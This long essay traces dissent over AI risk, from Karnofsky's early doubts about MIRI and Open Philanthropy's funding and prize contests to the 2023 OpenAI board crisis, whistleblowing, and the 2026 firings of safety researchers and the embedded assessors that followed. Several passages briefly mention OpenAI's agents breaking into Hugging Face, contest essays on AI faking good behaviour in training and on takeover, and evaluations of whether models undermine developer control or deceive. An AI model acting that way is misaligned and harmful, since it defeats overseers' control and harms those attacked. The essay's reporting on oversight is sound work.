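In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good with each dollar. That year Karnofsky first heard the case from Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute argued that a very powerful AI would not share human values unless people worked out beforehand how to give it those values. In a post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a good place for a donor's money.

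Supporters kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and in 2012 Karnofsky explained at length why he would not recommend it. The institute hoped to develop a theory for designing an AI with "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky was more pessimistic than the institute about whether such an AI would be safe. Even if the institute succeeded and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument, he put the chance that switching the AI on would lead to disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

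He also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the result to its user, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent acts on it. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since almost all software did, and thought a powerful tool could help researchers solve the safety problem. Some supporters replied that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's safety theory too.

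Other supporters said that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning, and noted that prominent people at the institute did too. Given the institute's finances, he thought withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not yet been clearly answered in writing.

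### What changed his mind

Karnofsky described his change of view in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). He had doubted the institute mainly because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that the experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to publish, and he guessed that the tool argument was one of them. In effect, he treated their silence as if it already reflected what informed people knew.

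In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues mostly had no particular objection, but either weren't interested in the subject or avoided it for fear of seeming unserious, which is a form of reputational herding.

For example, suppose the institute's argument is as likely to be right as wrong, and that experts who study it will endorse it 70% of the time if it is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. If they have studied it and said nothing, the chance that it is right falls from 50% to 24%. But if there is only a 10% chance that they have studied it, their silence lowers the chance that the argument is right to 48%.

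The biggest change came after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was much the same as the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it attracted a lot of praise, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his tool argument. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that there were no strong hidden objections.

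Developments in AI also weakened the tool argument. *Reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. *Deep learning*, which trains large networks of simple units on data, produced systems whose reasoning was hard to inspect, whereas Karnofsky had expected a tool to show its reasoning. He had also once thought developers could easily avoid building systems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

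His social circle changed too. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague with close ties to the effective altruism movement. Through Beckstead and others he met people at the institute who put the chance of their main scenarios at 1% or 10%, rather than relying on tiny probabilities. He considered his social life a relatively minor influence, though people are poor judges of how their friends affect them.

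By early 2015 he thought the risk was real, about eight years after he first heard the argument. The institute's basic case had hardly changed in that time. He had learned that informed people opposed it less than he had supposed, and he had watched AI develop in a direction that made agents more likely.

Karnofsky gave the institute a long hearing in 2012 and had no obvious financial reason to turn it down. Failing to convince someone like that is normally some evidence of a weak case, though he later judged that it was misleading here. But he also wrote that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones, and he was moved partly by the attention other people were paying to the subject. If each newly convinced person makes the next one easier to convince, an idea can spread whether or not it is true.

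### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and drew most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He did not think a global catastrophe caused by an AI accident was very likely, but he thought that the stakes justified the work, that few others were funding it, and that researchers could already start on useful technical problems.

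Karnofsky had therefore changed what his organisation did without adopting the pessimism of the people who first raised the subject. Minorities often have influence in this way, and it helps explain later quarrels about what to fund. He also warned that publicity about AI risk could lead to premature or harmful regulation.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped pay for a programme of AI safety research grants funded mainly by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy's own giving then grew quickly. Karnofsky said in a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017) that it recommended more than $100 million of grants across all causes in 2016, not counting gifts to GiveWell's top charities. In 2017 it committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

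In December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament had just shown how unconvinced superforecasters were about AI risk. Its later calls for proposals, listed in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, covered AI governance and ways to get more people working on the subject. Karnofsky left in April 2024, according to notes added to his old articles by the organisation, which is now called Coefficient Giving.

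### Paying to be proved wrong

Two funders offered money to anyone who could show they were mistaken about AI. The first was the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 Beckstead, who by then worked there, announced prizes for arguments that would shift the fund's stated probabilities about AGI. The fund defined AGI as AI that could do any job a person can for $25 an hour or less, or that had a comparably large effect on the world.

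| Question | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, people lose control of it, and humanity dies out or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The probabilities were Beckstead's own. He wrote that all the fund's work on AI might be "a misguided sideshow", and that better answers could change how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars. He also offered $200,000 for the best new critique of the fund's position. He thought Karnofsky's 2012 post was among the past works that might have won that prize, although Karnofsky no longer agreed with much of it.

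The fund would judge the entries itself, so a contestant had to persuade people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the opposite view. Beckstead acknowledged this and arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000.

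FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the contest closed. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. People who had spent weeks on an entry lost their chance of payment for reasons unrelated to AI or the quality of their arguments.

That same month, Open Philanthropy promised a replacement in Schukraft's *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022). The new contest accepted work published since the FTX contest began, but its top prize was $50,000, a thirtieth of the largest prize in the original. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The judges were an anonymous panel of its employees, whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe already ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended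 on how much it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the question.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners from 135 entries.

| Prize | Winner | Subject of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Interest rates as a sign that investors do not expect transformative AI soon |
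| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Why human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its training in safe behaviour |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Why AI is less than 1% likely, by default, to fake good behaviour during training |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Using comparable past events to estimate the chance of an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | Why AI that learns by imitating people is probably not an existential danger |
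| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe affects the overall risk |

Several of these essays argued that the danger was smaller than Open Philanthropy thought. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Among AI safety funders, people who think the risk is low are also dissenters, and their views can be well founded too.

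When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that the winning entries, taken together, had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He gave no figures. He added that the organisation had no single view, and that the judges had sometimes rewarded an essay for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected.

The small change could mean that the essays were weak, that the judges already knew the arguments, or that they were reluctant to change their minds. The contest's design makes these explanations hard to tell apart, because Open Philanthropy was going to pay six winners even if nobody changed their mind. The Future Fund's largest prizes would have revealed more, because it would pay $500,000 or more only if an argument moved its own probabilities by at least a specified amount. It had also promised some smaller prizes regardless.

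Some of the winning arguments had serious problems. In the discussion below Schukraft's announcement, Jaime Sevilla objected that Bates had treated people's estimates for each step as independent. Suppose one forecaster gives each of five steps a 90% chance and another gives each step 20%. Multiplying the steps gives overall estimates of 59% and 0.03%, which average about 30%. Drawing each step's estimate at random from the two forecasters instead gives an average of 5%, because a high estimate for one step no longer goes with high estimates for the others.

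### When one donor supplies most of the money

In 2016 Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on the scale of Musk, who was by then putting his effort and a lot of money into OpenAI. A field with so few large donors faces a constraint like the one Shleifer and Vishny described. A researcher may be right and still have to stop because one funder doesn't believe her.

Suppose a donor wrongly rejects a valuable project 30% of the time. If that donor is the only one, 30% of valuable projects get no money. With a second donor who judges equally well but independently, only 9% would get none. If the second donor copies the first donor's decision half the time, about 20% would get none.

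The Future Fund was only partly independent of Open Philanthropy, although it looked like a second opinion. Beckstead had worked there, and his explanation of the fund's probabilities relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's published reports. An error in those reports could have misled both funders even before FTX collapsed.

Open Philanthropy had also deliberately given a few people a lot of power over its grants. Karnofsky defended this in 2016 because he wanted to support unusual ideas that might do enormous good, and a committee might reject all of them. This allowed AI safety to become a priority soon after he changed his mind, but it also meant that his earlier doubts had been enough to keep the organisation out of the field.

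A funder can discourage some views without punishing anyone. Applicants read its published opinions, see who gets grants and propose similar work. A reader of Transformer, a publication about AI, complained that researchers who can't pay for their own work have to shape their ideas to appeal to a funder. Open Philanthropy tried to prevent this in its contest by keeping the judges anonymous and warning researchers not to treat the winning topics as a guide to its preferences. Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought some of the winning essays were poor, still worried that people would take them seriously because Open Philanthropy had picked them.

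### Why so few safety researchers called for a pause

By 2026 some people in the field thought this kind of pressure had shaped its most important decision, which was whether to call publicly for a pause in AI development. For years, few safety researchers had done so. Critics argued that it was easier to make a career out of supporting a particular safety method than out of calling for a pause. A researcher with a grant to make AI safe needs her method to look promising, and a pause might take away both her income and the work she enjoys. *What just happened?*, an essay addressed to researchers who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend, suggests that many of them also hold back because they want to stay in existing networks of power and money. The essay describes these researchers as more earnest about their effect on the world than other elite groups, and therefore expects more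 of them.

Critics also accused Open Philanthropy of being reluctant to fund people who wanted to stop the AI companies, and pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The organisation's call for work on AI governance listed six areas, including policy development, international governance, law and company policy. The list didn't include campaigning for a pause, but it didn't rule out research on one.

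Funders and researchers had other reasons to hesitate. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky worried that if a temporary ban covered only large training runs, companies could keep improving their methods and buying chips, and progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He also worried that badly designed rules might rely on companies' honesty, in which case the most cautious people would drop out of AI development and leave it to the least cautious.

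AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists common reasons for not trying to slow AI development, including that nobody could persuade enough people and that safety work may be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives. Karnofsky recalled that some early dissenters, the staff of the Singularity Institute, thought they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of anyone else. People who hope to build a safe AI first have less reason to ask everyone to stop.

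In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander gives a simpler explanation, which is that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause was very unlikely, so they prepared for a race. They wanted companies that took the danger seriously to be in the lead, and to use that lead for safety research at the last possible moment. ChatGPT then drew public attention, and a pause began to look possible. Alexander supports working for a pause but thinks many people have become too quick to abandon the backup plan. He particularly objects to the idea that careful companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do.

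Geoffrey Irving replied three days later, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of that idea. A company could pause on its own terms, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This would cost much less than closing down, and would show whether rivals were willing to pause too.

The career explanation and Alexander's explanation can both be true, since people more easily accept that a pause is impossible when their salaries depend on not having one. Alexander's account fits the timing better, because support for a pause grew when public opinion changed, while many researchers still depended on the same funders. People in the field also sincerely disagreed. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that when interviewees were asked about the field's mistakes, common answers included both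 supporting the leading AI companies and calling for an unhelpful pause. Comparing researchers on grants with equally worried people who have independent incomes would better test whether money kept anyone quiet.

### Whether early concern sped up AI

Some people think the worried minority's real failure was having too much influence. The blogger henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026) that people who feared AI helped create what they feared. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as a safety method, but it also turned language models into useful assistants that companies could sell.

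Other people from the same circles worked out *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. Investors could then spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run with some confidence about the result. At OpenAI, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer to train one language model, though many colleagues doubted it would work. He later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

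In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander points out that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings as the minority before they had companies, so they were not outsiders who borrowed its language to sell a product. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI supported a company that later became a leader in the AI race. Its staff have also moved to AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, whose writing Open Philanthropy cited in 2023 as broadly representing its judges' views, now works at Anthropic, as he states in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026).

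It is much harder to say how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of them, and henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. Google researchers had already invented the *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, and several rich companies were working on AI. The doubts of Amodei's colleagues suggest that OpenAI would have moved more slowly without him, but they don't show how long another company would have taken to try the same thing. The minority's efforts also produced most of the early research on AI safety, and nobody knows whether that research has reduced the danger by more than the extra speed has increased it.

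Karnofsky had predicted a version of this problem in 2012, when he wrote that the Singularity Institute's arguments would raise the risk of catastrophe if people accepted them. He thought a theory of "Friendly" AI would encourage people to build agents when they could have built safer tools. Companies did later build agents without the theory, but mainly because customers would pay for AI that could finish a task by itself.

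## Dissent inside OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI led to Holden Karnofsky joining the board, which gave someone worried about AI risk a vote on who ran the company. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the board majority that Edward Gramlich lacked at the Fed, but Altman was reinstated within five days.

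### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board kept control. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI advised them to think of their money almost as a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

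The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were on one side of the dispute. Toner, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and two directors from other technology businesses, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, were on the other.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The four directors dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. Brockman resigns from the company. Mira Murati, the technology chief, becomes interim chief executive. |
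| 18–19 November | Investors and senior staff press the board to bring Altman back. The talks fail, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. |
| 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman. Employees publish a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigns. |
| 21 November | The board agrees to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever give up their seats, and D'Angelo stays. |

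The employees had a lot of money at stake in a share sale that might well have collapsed without Altman. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was reportedly worth up to $1 billion, an average of about $1.3 million for each of the roughly 770 employees, though early employees held far more than recent recruits.

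Microsoft's technology chief promised OpenAI's staff jobs at matching pay, which made it much safer for them to threaten to leave. About 738 of the 770 eventually signed the letter, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he regretted it. If they had all left, the board would have been left with about 32 employees.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anybody stay. Staff and investors threatened to withdraw, much as Michael Burry's investors had tried to withdraw money from his fund. The threat to the board came much faster, and the board had no equivalent of the side pocket Burry used to keep investors' money in the fund.

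The letter also solved the employees' synchronization problem. Each new name made it safer for the next person to sign, until those who hadn't signed stood out. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and didn't want to work for Microsoft. The letter is therefore evidence that the staff could act together, but not that all 738 signers had each concluded that the board was wrong.

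Employees also had little evidence. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples even when staff asked for them. Toner later said that the directors had kept their plan secret because Altman would have tried to stop them. That doesn't explain why they said so little after firing him. A fuller explanation might have won over some of the staff, so the board failed partly because it didn't make a persuasive case.

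### Whether safety was the motive

Within days of his appointment, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Many people had believed that the directors dismissed Altman because they feared AI.

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents, it attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

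On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures, so they could not tell how well the procedures worked. In a 2025 court deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

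These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The directors may not have objected to any particular product, but decided that they couldn't oversee safety without being able to trust what the chief executive told them. So honesty was probably the immediate issue, and safety was one of the reasons it mattered. The episode is poor evidence of how OpenAI's staff judged the danger from AI, because the board never asked them to choose between Altman and a safer policy.

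### The departures of 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. The effort ended after both leaders announced their departures in May 2024, according to NBC DFW. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Within two weeks he joined Anthropic to do similar work.

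In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it still planned to honour the 20% promise. Altman answered that OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts across the whole company. This is a weaker commitment than giving that computing power to one team, because OpenAI can decide what counts as a safety effort.

Leike could leave and criticise OpenAI in public, and a rival was eager to hire him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, faced a harder choice when he left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it developed artificial general intelligence, and he wanted to be free to say so.

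OpenAI's exit agreement required departing employees never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose their *vested equity*, the share in the company that they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its share sales. Because OpenAI was private, anyone excluded might own equity worth millions on paper but have no practical way to sell it.

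### What refusing to sign cost Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He wrote afterwards that the equity he had given up was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times put it at about $1.7 million. If both figures are right, his family had roughly $2 million with the equity and $300,000 without it.

Even after giving this up, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could criticise OpenAI but couldn't reveal its secrets.

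The amount an employee could lose by speaking out would also have risen as OpenAI grew. By October 2025 investors valued the company at $500 billion. If the $1.7 million estimate was based on the $86 billion valuation, the same equity would have been worth almost $10 million by then, before accounting for dilution from new shares. Employees who expect AI to become extremely powerful have particular reason to expect such growth, so those most worried about AI's power may also believe they have the most to lose by speaking out.

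The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents containing such terms and his signature, though this doesn't prove he had read the details. Within a week OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. It later promised them the same access to share sales as current staff.

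Kokotajlo therefore kept the right to his equity, but he could not have known he would when he refused to sign. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity doesn't show that the threat was harmless, because OpenAI had no reason to carry it out against employees who signed. Suppose an employee with Kokotajlo's finances thought there was only a 20% chance that OpenAI would enforce the terms. The expected loss from refusing would still be $340,000. Many people would not risk most of their family's savings at those odds for the right to post criticism online.

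The agreements also make it hard to say how common dissent was, because former employees who had no complaints and those who had signed away the right to complain would both have been silent. Kokotajlo's case shows that the constraint was real and large, but not how many others it kept quiet or whether their criticisms were well founded.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Kokotajlo was among them, and six signed anonymously. The letter listed risks that ranged from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction", as VentureBeat reported.

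The signatories argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable (reported in The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up*, 2024). They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because these laws mainly protect people who report something illegal, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

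"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding equity. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and they would support a culture of open criticism. They would also not punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

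The last request is the hardest for a company to grant because it would let an employee decide that the proper channels had failed and then publish information that might help rivals or hackers. The signatories accepted that trade secrets needed protection, but an employee and a company could easily disagree about what was a trade secret and what was evidence of danger.

Platformer complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. Confidentiality agreements can legitimately prevent people from sharing details, but someone who has none can also cite an agreement as an excuse, and readers couldn't tell which applied. Even when dissenters are right, secrecy can make their case look weak to reasonable outsiders, who have to judge it without the evidence that persuaded the dissenters.

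Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later started the hedge fund Situational Awareness, had lost his job at OpenAI that April. He had written a memo warning that foreign spies, especially Chinese ones, could steal the company's models and methods. By his own account, summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was a different document, on preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Two and a half years later, a very similar dispute broke out over three other safety researchers.

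### The firings of October 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records to help it investigate its own systems. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company.

News came out on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the word "pacing", which gave *Pacing the Frontier* its name.

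OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that each researcher had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

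The researchers gave their side in social media posts and in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
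| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |

Korbak said he received no details and nothing in writing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI designs that might be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

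OpenAI had legitimate reasons to be strict. Balesni's work involved discussions with people at rival companies, and a safety researcher can leak a trade secret by mistake. Deliberately reading an executive's email would be serious. An employer may also have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel investigation. When Forlini asked about the case for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

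The researchers' account is also plausible. The Hugging Face investigation had embarrassed OpenAI, and two of the people OpenAI fired had worked on it. But the timing is weak evidence for their account, because the firings also came a month after the leak to The Information, when any company would have been scrutinizing how its staff handled secrets.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". Someone could break a rule in that situation while sincerely believing they were doing their job. The messages between Korbak and METR, and the policies in force when he sent them, would be much better evidence than either side's public statements. METR declined to comment on the firings, and OpenAI has not published the policies or the details of the violations.

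### How uncertainty can chill frank talk

Korbak and colleagues worried that their dismissal would make other employees afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. They wrote that everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed if behaviour that was normal one month could get someone fired the next.

This effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Suppose a safety researcher has 100 frank conversations with outside evaluators in a year, and believes each has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting her fired. By that estimate, her chance of losing her job over the year is about 10%. If the firings raise her estimate to one in 200, the yearly chance becomes about 39%. She might cut the conversations short or stop having them, even if she thinks her former colleagues did break the rules.

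Clear rules would reduce this fear more than a general promise not to punish dissent. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, keep its promises to outside evaluators, and preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. They did not ask for their jobs back. The research leader wrote in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

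It is less clear how much the firings deterred other employees from speaking out. The researchers had already left when they wrote the letter, and they had a reason to think their treatment had frightened others. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had been willing to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but signing an approved sort of public appeal is quite different from sharing details with an evaluator, and the firings concerned the handling of information. A confidential survey of OpenAI's safety staff before and after October would have been much better evidence.

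In 2023, the dissenting directors faced staff and investors who could leave. Kokotajlo's main constraint was the threat to his savings. The main constraint on safety researchers in 2026 was uncertainty about which conversations could get them fired. They could not avoid this uncertainty by keeping quiet in public, because some of them needed those conversations to do their work.

### What the law protects

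California has since given some AI employees the kind of protection that "A Right to Warn" said was missing. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models.

Such an employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a *catastrophic risk*, even if nobody has broken a law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger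 exists, but doesn't have to prove it.

Protection depends heavily on whom the employee tells.

| Where a covered employee takes the concern | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The California attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| The company's anonymous reporting channel | Yes, and large developers must provide one |
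| A private evaluator such as METR | Not by itself |
| A journalist or the public | Not by itself |

Under SB 53, a company cannot use a contract to block protected reports. But the law doesn't create a general right to criticise an employer, so it would have solved only part of Kokotajlo's problem. It also does little for employees outside safety roles who notice something alarming.

The law makes cases over protected reports easier to win. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Korbak's conversations with METR would not count as protected reports on their own, even if they were closely related to safety. He would need to show that he had also raised a qualifying danger with a manager or public authority, and that this contributed to his dismissal.

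The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would reach further. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide, including those who take their concerns to Congress. Workers who won a case could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. But the bill had not become law when OpenAI fired the three researchers, and as introduced it didn't protect disclosures to private evaluators either.

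### The assessors OpenAI let in

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it didn't. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names METR as one of four organisations that would examine the company's safety work from inside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and the assessors' own announcements describe what each organisation will do.

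| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase focuses on that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks, with access to a handful of models |
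| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but he thought they fell short of Altman's promise in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI told NPR that no established standards existed for such work and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

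Apollo Research's assessors can publish their conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI can't request a removal simply because a finding makes the company look bad. The assessors can also say how the removals affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. This is a useful safeguard because readers will know that something is missing, but they still won't be able to judge the missing evidence, which was also the difficulty with the "Right to Warn" letter.

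Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could not publish the finding.

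Employees with worries will find it hard to use the assessors as a confidential channel. OpenAI approves a list of staff whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But an employee who fears for her job may not want the company to know she asked for a meeting.

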